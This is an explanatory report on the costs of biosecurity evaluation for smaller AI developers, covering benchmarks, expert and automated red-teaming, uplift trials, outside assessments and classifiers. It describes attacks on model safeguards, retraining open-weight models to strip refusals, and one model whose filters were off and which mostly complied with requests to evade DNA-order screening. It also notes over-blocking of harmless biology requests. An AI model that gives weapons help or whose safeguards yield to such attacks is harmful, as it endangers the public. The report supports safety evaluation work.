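# What biosecurity red-teaming and evaluation cost smaller AI developers

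## What does a developer have to pay for, and who counts as a smaller developer?

A biosecurity evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause biological harm, for instance by explaining how to grow a dangerous virus. These tests range from written questions to laboratory trials. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models run them before release and, if the results are worrying, add safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. This work requires biologists, engineers and computing, all of which cost money. The expense almost certainly won't prevent a company with billions of dollars from building a model, but it is less clear whether it could prevent a university group or a start-up from doing so. Some critics of AI regulation argue that safety rules protect incumbents.

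Developers test for other dangers too, but biology gets special attention. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic points out that a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have removed obstacles that once held attackers back. Earlier that year, Anthropic had switched on stronger protections with its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help attackers who had basic scientific training. OpenAI took a similar precaution without definitive evidence of danger, according to *ChatGPT agent*, its safety document for a product that browses the web and runs code. Several companies did the same in 2025, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

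By September 2026, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon (*System Card*, 2026). In November, OpenAI rated both of its GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A developer whose model reaches this level has to budget for safeguards as well as tests.

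### The five cost items

The bill has five parts: benchmarks, expert red-teaming, uplift studies, outside assessment and ongoing safeguards.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored the same way for every model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, has written several. Its Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes another set, with 542 prompts that PhD-level experts wrote to test whether a model refuses hazardous requests and still answers harmless ones. Most of the cost is presumably fixed, because before the first model is tested, experts write the questions, other experts answer them to provide a human score for comparison, and engineers build the software that runs the tests. Each additional model then takes some computing and a little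 staff time. SecureBio now runs the 542 prompts regularly on models from ten developers.

The fixed cost recurs from time to time because benchmarks become outdated. In April 2026 SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert who had taken the virology test, and SecureBio has since released a version that is harder to pass by shortcuts. New test material also costs something. For one GPT-6.2 test, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, according to OpenAI's own account, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). The model had to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support, and the answers could not have been on the internet.

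Expert red-teaming means that specialists probe a model by hand, looking for dangerous help or for failures of its safeguards. The developer pays for their hours, and pays again for each new model. The number of hours can be small. In SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in total. They assessed the model's knowledge and how willing it was to share it. They did not make a concerted attempt to break its safeguards, which would take more hours, some of them from people with a different skill. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, warns in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few experts combine deep subject knowledge with the ability to draw out what a model can do, so their scarcity may matter more to a small developer than their hourly rate.

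An uplift study is an experiment that compares people who have a model with people who have only ordinary resources, to measure what the model adds. In Anthropic's planning trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet; the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts then graded the plans against a detailed rubric, and the groups using Claude 4 models scored much higher. A developer running a study like this pays for the participants' and graders' time. A laboratory version adds bench space, supplies and supervision. Anthropic ran a small laboratory study in 2024, with eight people and basic procedures, and saw no sign of uplift, though eight people are far too few to settle the question. It shared sponsorship of the larger follow-up, working through the Frontier Model Forum and with Sentinel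 Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention. Each study has a fixed cost, which a developer has to pay for every model only if every model needs its own study.

Outside assessment means that an independent organisation does the testing, usually once per model. The Frontier Model Forum lists three purposes: to check the developer's own tests, to try different methods, and to supply expertise that the developer lacks. A start-up with no biologists would mostly be paying for expertise. In that case the outside team's benchmarks and red-teaming replace the developer's own, so adding up all five items would count the same hours twice.

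SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the most recent published example of such work. The team got access on 26 October, sent first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. During testing, it found that an early version of the model, with its separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. Earlier models had refused all of them under the same condition. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. Whoever pays the assessor, the developer has its own costs, because its engineers have to prepare special versions of the model, including one with no biological safeguards, and serve them to the testers.

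Ongoing safeguards are the only item a developer keeps paying for as long as the model is in use. The main safeguard is often a classifier, a smaller model or program that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The developer pays a fixed cost to build it, and running it adds a little computing to every request.

A developer also has to pay to maintain its safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced blocked biology requests by about 85% because too many harmless ones were being caught, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. Staff also have to decide who may have fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one model in two forms, a public one with strong biology safeguards and another for organisations that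 apply and pass a check. Someone has to watch for misuse as well. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

Spending on safeguards produces uneven results. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers on the same test refused more than 90%.

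### Fixed and marginal cost

A fixed cost does not grow with the size of the model or the number of users. A marginal cost is the cost of testing one more model or serving one more request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark costs $300,000 to build and $2,000 to run on one model. A developer that builds it alone pays $302,000 for its first test and $2,000 for its second. If ten developers split the cost of building it and each tests one model, they pay $320,000 in total, or $32,000 each, about a tenth of what each would pay alone.

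Fixed costs are the main worry for small developers, because a university group pays the same $300,000 as a company with a thousand times its budget. The cost of running a classifier, by contrast, is close to nothing with few customers and rises with use. A small developer's total cost therefore depends largely on how large the fixed costs are and whether it can use someone else's benchmark, study or classifier instead of making its own.

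### Four illustrative developers

"Smaller developer" here means an organisation that trains its own models and has less than $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold California's frontier AI law also uses. This definition excludes firms that build products on another company's model. It also excludes some companies with modest AI programmes, such as Naver, a South Korean internet group with billions of dollars in revenue.

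Four illustrative developers cover the range. Their training budgets are assumptions, set at round numbers that rise by a factor of ten. They include all spending on research, staff and computing to produce one model, not just the final training run. The named organisations are examples of the kind of developer meant, and their real budgets may be quite different.

| Illustrative developer | Assumed training budget (research, staff and computing) | Real organisations of this kind |
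|---|---|---|
| Academic group with a biological AI model | $1 million | Institute for Protein Design, University of Washington |
| Open-weight start-up | $10 million | Arcee AI, Prime Intellect |
| Start-up near the frontier | $100 million | Magic, Cohere |
| Frontier developer | $1 billion | Anthropic, OpenAI |

The first three are smaller developers, and the fourth is there for comparison. They would not all buy the same things.

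A biological AI model learns mainly from DNA or protein sequences, not text, so question sets written for chatbots reveal little about it. The usual safeguard would be to control who can use it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out how to match access to risk. NTI also asks funders to give free or cheap hosting to developers who follow such procedures, a request that makes sense only if hosting is a real burden for them. Most developers of these models now spend nothing on safeguards. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey in which 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any.

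The open-weight start-up publishes its model's parameters, so anyone can run and alter the model. A classifier on the start-up's servers has no effect on copies running elsewhere, but the start-up can still pay for tests and for filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

Start-ups near the frontier differ in whether their safety policies name biological weapons as a risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation nonprofit METR, compares twelve companies' published policies. Magic, which builds coding models, lists help with biological weapons as a potential threat and promises to develop detailed tests before it deploys frontier models. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, names malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs among its concerns, but not biological weapons. Two firms of roughly the same type could therefore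 have very different biosecurity testing costs because of the policies they chose.

### Why prices are scarce

Hardly anyone publishes what red-teaming and evaluations cost, partly because of confidentiality. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in a review covering GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators but does not name them. OpenAI's pre-release testing took place under non-disclosure agreements. The review found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, so it is unclear whether they paid for any.

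SecureBio is more open than most about who pays for its assessments. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes no funding for others, and promises to disclose which arrangement applies. It does not promise to disclose amounts, and developers can ask it to redact confidential business information.

Grants or governments also pay for much of the testing, so it has no market price. METR runs on donations and has accepted no money from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free model access. The European Commission's AI Office has chosen a group that includes SecureBio (2026) to develop tests for biological threats, and the American government gave SecureBio an earlier award. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the demand. They suggest that top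 AI companies each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they put at $10 million to $50 million. The proposed contribution would cover every kind of risk, so it gives little indication of what one biological assessment costs.

Public price lists also give little information about what safeguards cost. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and $40 per million output tokens for both forms of its newest model, although one form has stricter classifiers.

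Even a leaked invoice for one developer's evaluation would be hard to generalise from. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so two "biological evaluations" may have little in common. The practical alternative is to price each component separately, using hourly rates for experts, published token prices for computing and laboratories' charges for laboratory time.

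## What do benchmarks and expert red-teaming cost?

Creating a new biology benchmark costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, while running an existing one on another model may cost a few hundred. For a developer that uses existing benchmarks, most of the cost is specialists' time.

### Building a benchmark

In February 2026, METR estimated the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at $0.4 million, which works out to about $1,240 for each of its 322 questions. It estimated the cost of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. LAB-Bench, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, covers research tasks such as reading figures and spotting errors in laboratory protocols.

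The LAB-Bench figure matches a two-year grant of $2,946,250 that Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended for FutureHouse to create biology benchmarks. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* (2024) dates the award to March 2024. FutureHouse published LAB-Bench the same year, so the grant probably paid for later work too, and LAB-Bench alone may have cost much less than $2.9 million.

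BioTIER, SecureBio's set of 542 prompts for testing refusals, has no published price. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 specialists wrote the prompts by hand and that each prompt needed consensus approval over three rounds of review. If writing and reviewing took five hours per prompt at $150 an hour, the set cost about $400,000. At the virology test's cost per question, it would be closer to $670,000, though that test also needed original microscope images and a panel of virologists to take it.

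Smaller developers seldom have to pay these costs. The AI Safety Fund supported the virology test and a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, and safety teams, regulators and academics can now use the virology questions. Developers can request BioTIER from its makers, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. FutureHouse released 80% of LAB-Bench publicly and withheld 20% to detect models trained on the questions. The software is also free, and an engineer can start a test with a single command using Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench* code.

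### Running an existing benchmark

The computing cost of a question set is the number of questions, times the number of repeats, times the price of the tokens in each question and answer. Marshall and colleagues, for example, ran BioTIER on 52 models and gave each model every prompt ten times, producing 5,420 answers per model. Three small, cheap models graded the answers by majority vote, so nobody had to read them all.

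GPT-5.5 launched at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to *GPT-5.5* (2026), an independent analysis of the launch. If each prompt has 200 tokens and each answer has 4,000, including the model's reasoning before it replies, the input would cost about $5 in total and the output about $650. With 1,000-token answers, the total would be about $170, and with 16,000-token answers, about $2,600. At the higher prices Anthropic charges for its newest model, the 4,000-token case would cost about $880. Grading adds a little to each figure.

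On these assumptions, testing one more model costs about one six-hundredth as much as writing the prompts did. A developer testing its own model may pay even less, since it pays for the computing but not for another company's profit margin.

A fuller set of tests doesn't raise the cost much. Reflection AI, a newer company, ran BioTIER and four of SecureBio's knowledge tests on Beam, its first open-weight model, and on 12 other open models (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). It ran each test three times per model, with a limit of 65,536 tokens per answer. The five tests have about 1,360 questions in total, assuming 200 for the one whose size is not public. With 4,000-token answers, three runs would cost about $500 per model at GPT-5.5's price. If every answer ran to the limit, which is very unlikely, they would cost about $8,000 per model.

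Developers could save money by asking fewer questions. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that researchers have cut the computing for some question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in nearly the same order. But a set that is large enough to rank models may still miss the rare dangerous answers that a biosecurity team is looking for. In BioTIER, a single theme accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models answered when they should have refused. A small sample could easily have missed that theme, and at these prices developers have little reason to take that risk.

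Repeating the test matters more. Marshall and colleagues re-ran four models within weeks and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for dangerous prompts had risen by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12. Companies that serve a model from their own computers can change its safeguards at any time. Running BioTIER monthly would cost such a company about $7,900 a year on the 4,000-token assumption. An open-weight developer has less need to repeat the test, because its published parameters don't change.

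### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when models score so well that testers learn little from a high score. For biosecurity, this becomes a problem once models beat human experts. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score is ambiguous because written questions leave out much of the difficulty of real laboratory work. Developers can therefore use a benchmark to clear a weak model cheaply, but not to establish that a strong model is dangerous.

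The virology test shows how quickly a benchmark can stop being useful. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them. SecureBio reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every expert who had taken the test, and that GPT-5.5 later did the same. The $0.4 million spent on the test gave companies at the frontier almost no time in which a low score could have shown that their models lacked expert-level virology knowledge.

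METR observes that models beat most benchmarks within months, so the yearly cost is much higher than the cost of building one benchmark suggests. If a $0.4 million benchmark can rule out danger for six months, it costs about $67,000 a month. Developers still rely heavily on benchmarks. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

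Smaller developers get more use out of an old benchmark because their models are often weaker. A start-up whose model scores well below the experts may get reassurance for a few hundred dollars. But the number of such start-ups is shrinking. Reflection AI found that Beam scored 48.5% on a molecular biology test where 33% is enough to beat the median expert, and that seven of the 12 other open models scored higher.

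Reflection AI used its results to make a different argument. It asked whether Beam would add to the danger from comparable open-weight models that anyone can already download, and rated the added biological risk as "Limited". A benchmark can still support that comparison after models have outscored the experts. But the comparison is reassuring only to the extent that the existing models are safe, and they are not especially safe. In the BioTIER tests, the best open-weight model refused 47.1% of the prompts it should have refused.

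### Expert red-teaming

When a benchmark can't show that a model is safe, developers have people test it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tested a model on their own biological scenarios and scored how much it would help a novice. OpenAI treats attacks on particular safeguards as a separate kind of testing.

Some developers and testers disclose how many hours their experts spent on testing. SecureBio's three biologists spent a total of 22 hours on GPT-5.5, an average of less than one working day each, although the team had access to the model for eight days. Reflection AI bought 1,500 hours through two companies that supply contract experts, 1,000 from Handshake and 500 from Mercor. Those hours covered 13 kinds of harm, from biological weapons to copyright, so an even split would give biology about 115 hours.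 Reflection's own staff added 96 hours and more than 2,000 attempted attacks, also spread over many subjects.

More often, companies disclose only how long testers had access. An AI model compiled the list in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and miclchen spot-checked it. According to that list, the UK's AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft had more than 70 experts test GPT-5 for several weeks. Most of these tests either covered much more than biology or didn't cover it at all, and access time is a poor guide to hours worked, as the GPT-5.5 case shows.

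The hours can be turned into money with a simple formula:

Cost = (experts × hours each × hourly rate) + management + computing

The hourly rates below are assumptions. About $100 might cover an employed scientist, including overheads, and $250 might cover an experienced consultant. Management costs, set at half the cost of expert time, cover recruiting, vetting and briefing the experts and writing up their findings.

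| Case | Experts × hours each | Hourly rate | Expert time | Management | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 × 8 | $100 | $2,400 | $1,200 | $400 | $4,000 |
| Middle | 5 × 24 | $150 | $18,000 | $9,000 | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| High | 10 × 40 | $250 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $160,000 |

The low case is close to SecureBio's manual work on GPT-5.5, and the middle case is close to Beam's biology share. In the high case, ten specialists work full-time for a week. Hours account for most of the spread, rising about seventeenfold from the low case to the high case, while the hourly rate rises two and a half times. None of the three cases includes a serious attempt to break a company's classifiers.

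Software can do part of the attacking. Reflection AI hired Gray Swan, a security company, whose automated attacker made up to 200 attempts at each of 50 biological scenarios. If each of those attempts, at most 10,000 in total, used 10,000 output tokens at GPT-5.5's price, the computing would cost $3,000, before Gray Swan's fee. The attacks rarely worked in biology and chemistry, and fewer than half of the scenarios produced even one success. Someone with biological training still has to write the scenarios and decide what counts as a dangerous answer, so automation saves more of the attackers' time than the experts'.

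### Why agent tests cost more

An agent test gives the model tools and a job with many steps, such as designing DNA fragments or running protein-design software. SecureBio now uses such tests alongside its question sets. Testers learn more from them about what a model can do, but they cost more because the model writes much more text and usually has to reread its earlier work at each step. Results also vary so much between attempts that testers need to run more than one.

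Hugging Face gives the most useful public prices, although they come from general tests of coding, science and web use. One research project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per run, compared with about 12 cents for a BioTIER answer on the assumptions above. Agent costs vary widely, with one pass through a single benchmark costing as much as $2,829. Repeating the whole project eight times for reliability would cost about $320,000. Shortcuts also save less on agent benchmarks, which researchers have shrunk by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 while preserving the ranking of models.

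SecureBio's two agent benchmarks for GPT-5.5 contained 12 tasks, so 20 attempts at each task would make 240 runs. At $1.84 a run, they would cost about $440, but long biological tasks probably use more text than average. At a million output tokens per run, the total would be $7,200, and at three million it would be $21,600. Some tests also require extra computers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio added a benchmark in which the agent rebuilds a published biological AI tool from its scientific paper. Hugging Face calculates that one evaluation on a general benchmark, in which agents replicate machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500.

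Part of the money spent on an evaluation can be wasted if the model refuses tasks. GPT-5.5 refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest. Testing a version of the model trained not to refuse solves this problem.

Open-ended investigations can cost far more. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's 2026 inquiry into an attack on Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's agents, used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. The inquiry was not a biological test, and OpenAI supplied the credits free, but it shows how large the computing bill can get when investigators use agents on a big enough problem. A start-up might have to buy those credits at list price, whereas OpenAI could supply credits for its own models.

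### Outside assessment before release

An outside assessment includes the same work, plus a report. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio ran four knowledge benchmarks and three agent benchmarks, and its scientists questioned the model manually. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. OpenAI says payment never depends on the result, but it does not disclose the amounts.

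The cost of expert red-teaming can be roughly estimated from the time it takes. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 and 15 working days with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to miclchen, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. Three people working for one week at $100 an hour would cost $12,000. Five people for three weeks at $150 would cost $90,000, and eight people for four weeks at $250 would cost $320,000. These figures don't include computing.

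Open-weight developers may also need to test retrained versions of their models, and this testing is harder to buy. Retraining can remove a model's refusals or teach it more biology, so testing only the released version may understate the danger. Before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. It then asked outside assessors to review the method rather than repeat the experiment, because few organisations outside the major laboratories have the necessary equipment and skills. Such a review costs much less than a second experiment, but it still requires someone to run the first.

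### Assessing risk without testing the model

The cheapest approach is to have experts use published research to judge the risk. Smith, Rose and colleagues propose this for specialised biological AI models in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*. A test of whether a protein-design tool can produce new toxins doesn't work for a tool that assembles genomes, so each kind of tool would need its own expensive benchmark. Experts can instead read the literature, talk to the people who build and use the tools, and pick out the few categories that deserve direct testing. Two specialists working for a week at $150 an hour each would cost $12,000, and one assessment might serve every developer of a similar tool.

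This method also avoids a hazard, since a test that has a tool perform a step towards a weapon may itself produce dangerous information. But it misses anything that nobody has written down, such as an ability that appears for the first time in a new model, or a safeguard that fails when a user rephrases a request. It is a reasonable first step for an academic group with a narrow biological model, but a poor substitute for testing a general chatbot near the frontier, because such a model can improve a great deal between versions and the literature lags behind.

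### The price of a basic package

A basic package for a general-purpose language model consists of existing benchmarks, a short red-teaming exercise by experts and one outside assessment. All the totals below are calculated from assumptions and are not price quotes.

| Component | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing benchmarks and engineers' time | $2,500 | $21,000 | $68,000 |
| Short expert red-team | $4,000 | $30,000 | $160,000 |
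| One outside assessment | $12,500 | $99,000 | $348,000 |
| **Total** | **$19,000** | **$150,000** | **$576,000** |

The benchmark line includes time for engineers to set up the tests and prepare versions of the model for outside testers. This is 20 hours at $100 an hour in the low case, 80 hours at $150 in the middle case and 160 hours at $250 in the high case. Computing adds $500, $9,000 or $28,000, and the outside assessment includes the same amount again. The low case covers only question sets. The middle and high cases add 240 agent runs, with one million output tokens per run in the middle case and three million in the high case.

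If the outside team does all the benchmarking and red-teaming, the middle total falls to about $110,000, including the developer's own engineering. The package excludes new benchmarks, laboratory studies, safeguards and the retraining test for open-weight models. It also covers only one round of testing, so a developer that finds and fixes a serious problem will have to pay for at least some of the work again.

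## What does an uplift study cost, and does each developer need its own?

The largest published laboratory uplift study cost $1.9 million, more than three times the high estimate for a basic package of tests. Studies that people complete at a computer probably cost between $100,000 and $600,000. A smaller developer can often avoid paying for either kind by relying on a study of stronger models, but this works much less well if the developer publishes its model's parameters.

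### How a study works

Organisers first recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, usually novices with some scientific education. Recruitment can be slow. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon staff and outside weapons specialists ran a study of a pre-release model. They invited more than 7,000 people, registered over 2,000, checked each person's background by hand and ended up with 527 usable participants.

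The organisers then assign participants to groups at random, so that the more able or motivated people don't all end up in one group. The control group can use the internet but no AI model, because a lot of dangerous information is already online. Keeping the control group away from AI has become harder now that search engines show AI summaries above their results.

Both groups attempt the same tasks, and graders score the results without knowing which group produced them. An ethics board has to approve the plan before the study starts, and a laboratory study also needs a biosafety review.

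The money for an uplift study goes on recruitment, participants' pay, expert graders, secure computers, laboratory space and staff. Random assignment itself costs almost nothing. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) lists pay, software and security as the main expenses of a study with 100 people. OpenAI looked for savings but found few, because security was non-negotiable and a thorough test needed that many people and the time each of them spent.

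### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician assigned 77 of them to use models without safety classifiers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models so that the groups started at the same level.

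The participants then worked alone for 39 sessions of four hours each. They attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. They had no protocols and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed them across groups, so the scientists who scored them couldn't tell who had used AI.

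Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median predictions were higher, at 27% with models and 12% without, and the virologists were the furthest off.

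The models may still have helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

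The trial was too small to support a stronger conclusion, because far fewer people completed the core tasks than the researchers had expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% in the control group and 40.4% in the model group. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard sample-size formula suggests that a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. That is more than three times the number Active Site recruited.

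The researchers also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. They supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product from start to finish. The results apply to novices using mid-2025 models, which are now far less capable than the best models.

Parry and colleagues also measured how much the result changed people's estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 people who answered both surveys left their estimate unchanged.

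### Where the $1.9 million went

The cost figure comes from METR, whose researcher Luca Righetti was one of the trial's two senior authors. The figure works out to about $12,400 per participant. METR also says that four people worked on the trial in a dedicated capacity for more than a year, but it doesn't break down the cost.

Job adverts allow a rough reconstruction of the costs. Mercor's *Chemistry Specialist*, a copy of the 2025 recruitment notice, offered $5,000 for 12 weeks, or $20 to $22 an hour. The trial lasted eight weeks and 156 hours, so participants probably earned $3,100 to $5,000 each, or $480,000 to $765,000 altogether. Four staff for a year would cost $800,000 at $100 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for an employed scientist. If the $1.9 million includes staff salaries, $330,000 to $620,000 remains for laboratory space, equipment, supplies and outside services.

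Repeating the trial should take less staff time, since the tasks and procedures now exist, but participants have become more expensive. Active Site's *Summer Humanities Fellow*, an advert for a similar eight-week study in summer 2026, offered $26.25 an hour plus a bonus of $230 to $2,400, for a total of $4,300 to $6,500 per person. No results from that study appear to be public yet.

### Cheaper designs

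Most uplift studies involve no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports one such study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

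Active Site's participants used many of the same models that summer and showed no clear benefit on the core tasks. The computer study can therefore give an early warning, but it can't replace a laboratory trial. The study may not add much to a benchmark either, because the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Where they did, a developer could get a similar warning by running the questions on its model for a few hundred dollars.

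Small laboratory studies have the opposite weakness, because they test realistic work on very few people. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience in biology, to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. The task took about three days, and each person had two attempts. Four of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished, compared with three of the five with only the internet. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the two groups even harder to compare. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs should record how people use AI and where they fail, rather than aim for statistical significance.

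In planning trials, participants write a plan instead of doing laboratory work. In Anthropic's two-day trials, described earlier, people with Claude 4 models scored higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Gupta and colleagues ran a larger version, with 139 people in the biology part, and found that their model gave no material help with biological weapons. They counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising an earlier plan. The two studies used different models, tasks and scoring, so it is hard to say which of these explains the different results.

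OpenAI's study from January 2024 is mainly of historical interest. It gave 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students up to five hours for research tasks, and half of each group could use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students with it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

None of these five studies has a published price. The estimates below assume hourly rates of $30 for novices, $150 for experts (both participants and graders), and $100 for staff and the Los Alamos employees.

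| Study | Participants | Grading or observation | Staff | Other | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer tasks, 57 novices | $37,000 | – | $200,000 | – | $240,000 |
| Los Alamos pilot, 10 employees | $38,000 | $38,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $190,000 |
| Anthropic planning trial, 20 people (assumed) | $10,000 | $24,000 | $100,000 | – | $130,000 |
| Amazon planning trial, biology part, 139 people | $44,000 | $276,000 | $200,000 | – | $520,000 |
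| OpenAI's GPT-4 study, 100 people | $45,000 | $75,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $370,000 |

Participants' hours are based on published time limits where those exist, and total at most 1,236 for the computer tasks. The Los Alamos row assumes 16 attempts of three full days, each with one observer. For Anthropic, the estimate uses two experts spending four hours on each plan. The Amazon participants wrote 184 biology plans, and experts graded each one four to six times. The estimate assumes that each plan took a full day to write and was graded five times, at two hours per grading. For OpenAI, the estimate uses two graders spending half an hour on each of 500 answers, plus $50,000 for security.

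Staff time is the weakest assumption in these estimates. They assume six months of one person's work for the Los Alamos and Anthropic studies and 12 months for the others. Doubling the staff time would raise the Anthropic estimate from about $130,000 to $230,000.

The Amazon study is the only one in which grading costs more than staff. Gupta and colleagues name expert grading as a significant cost and suggest that AI systems could give first scores for experts to check. A developer may also have to pay for some of the work twice. Amazon's model gave material help with radiological weapons, so the company added safeguards and tested it again.

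### Are staff scarcer than money?

METR argues that cost is less of a barrier than people assume, noting that the Active Site trial cost less than METR's estimate for the LAB-Bench benchmark. METR thinks it is harder to find people who can design and pilot laboratory tasks, get ethics approval, manage 153 participants and read hundreds of pages of conversations to find where a model gave bad advice.

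The estimates above fit this argument, since staff are the largest cost in four of the five studies. A start-up without biologists would struggle to run a trial even if someone gave it the money. But METR is comparing one research project with another, which is the right comparison for a large funder choosing what to pay for but doesn't make $1.9 million affordable for a start-up.

METR also says that most of the costs are fixed, and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Active Site added GPT-5 to its trial on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. But its participants could switch freely between models, so the result applies to the set of models as a whole and not to any single one.

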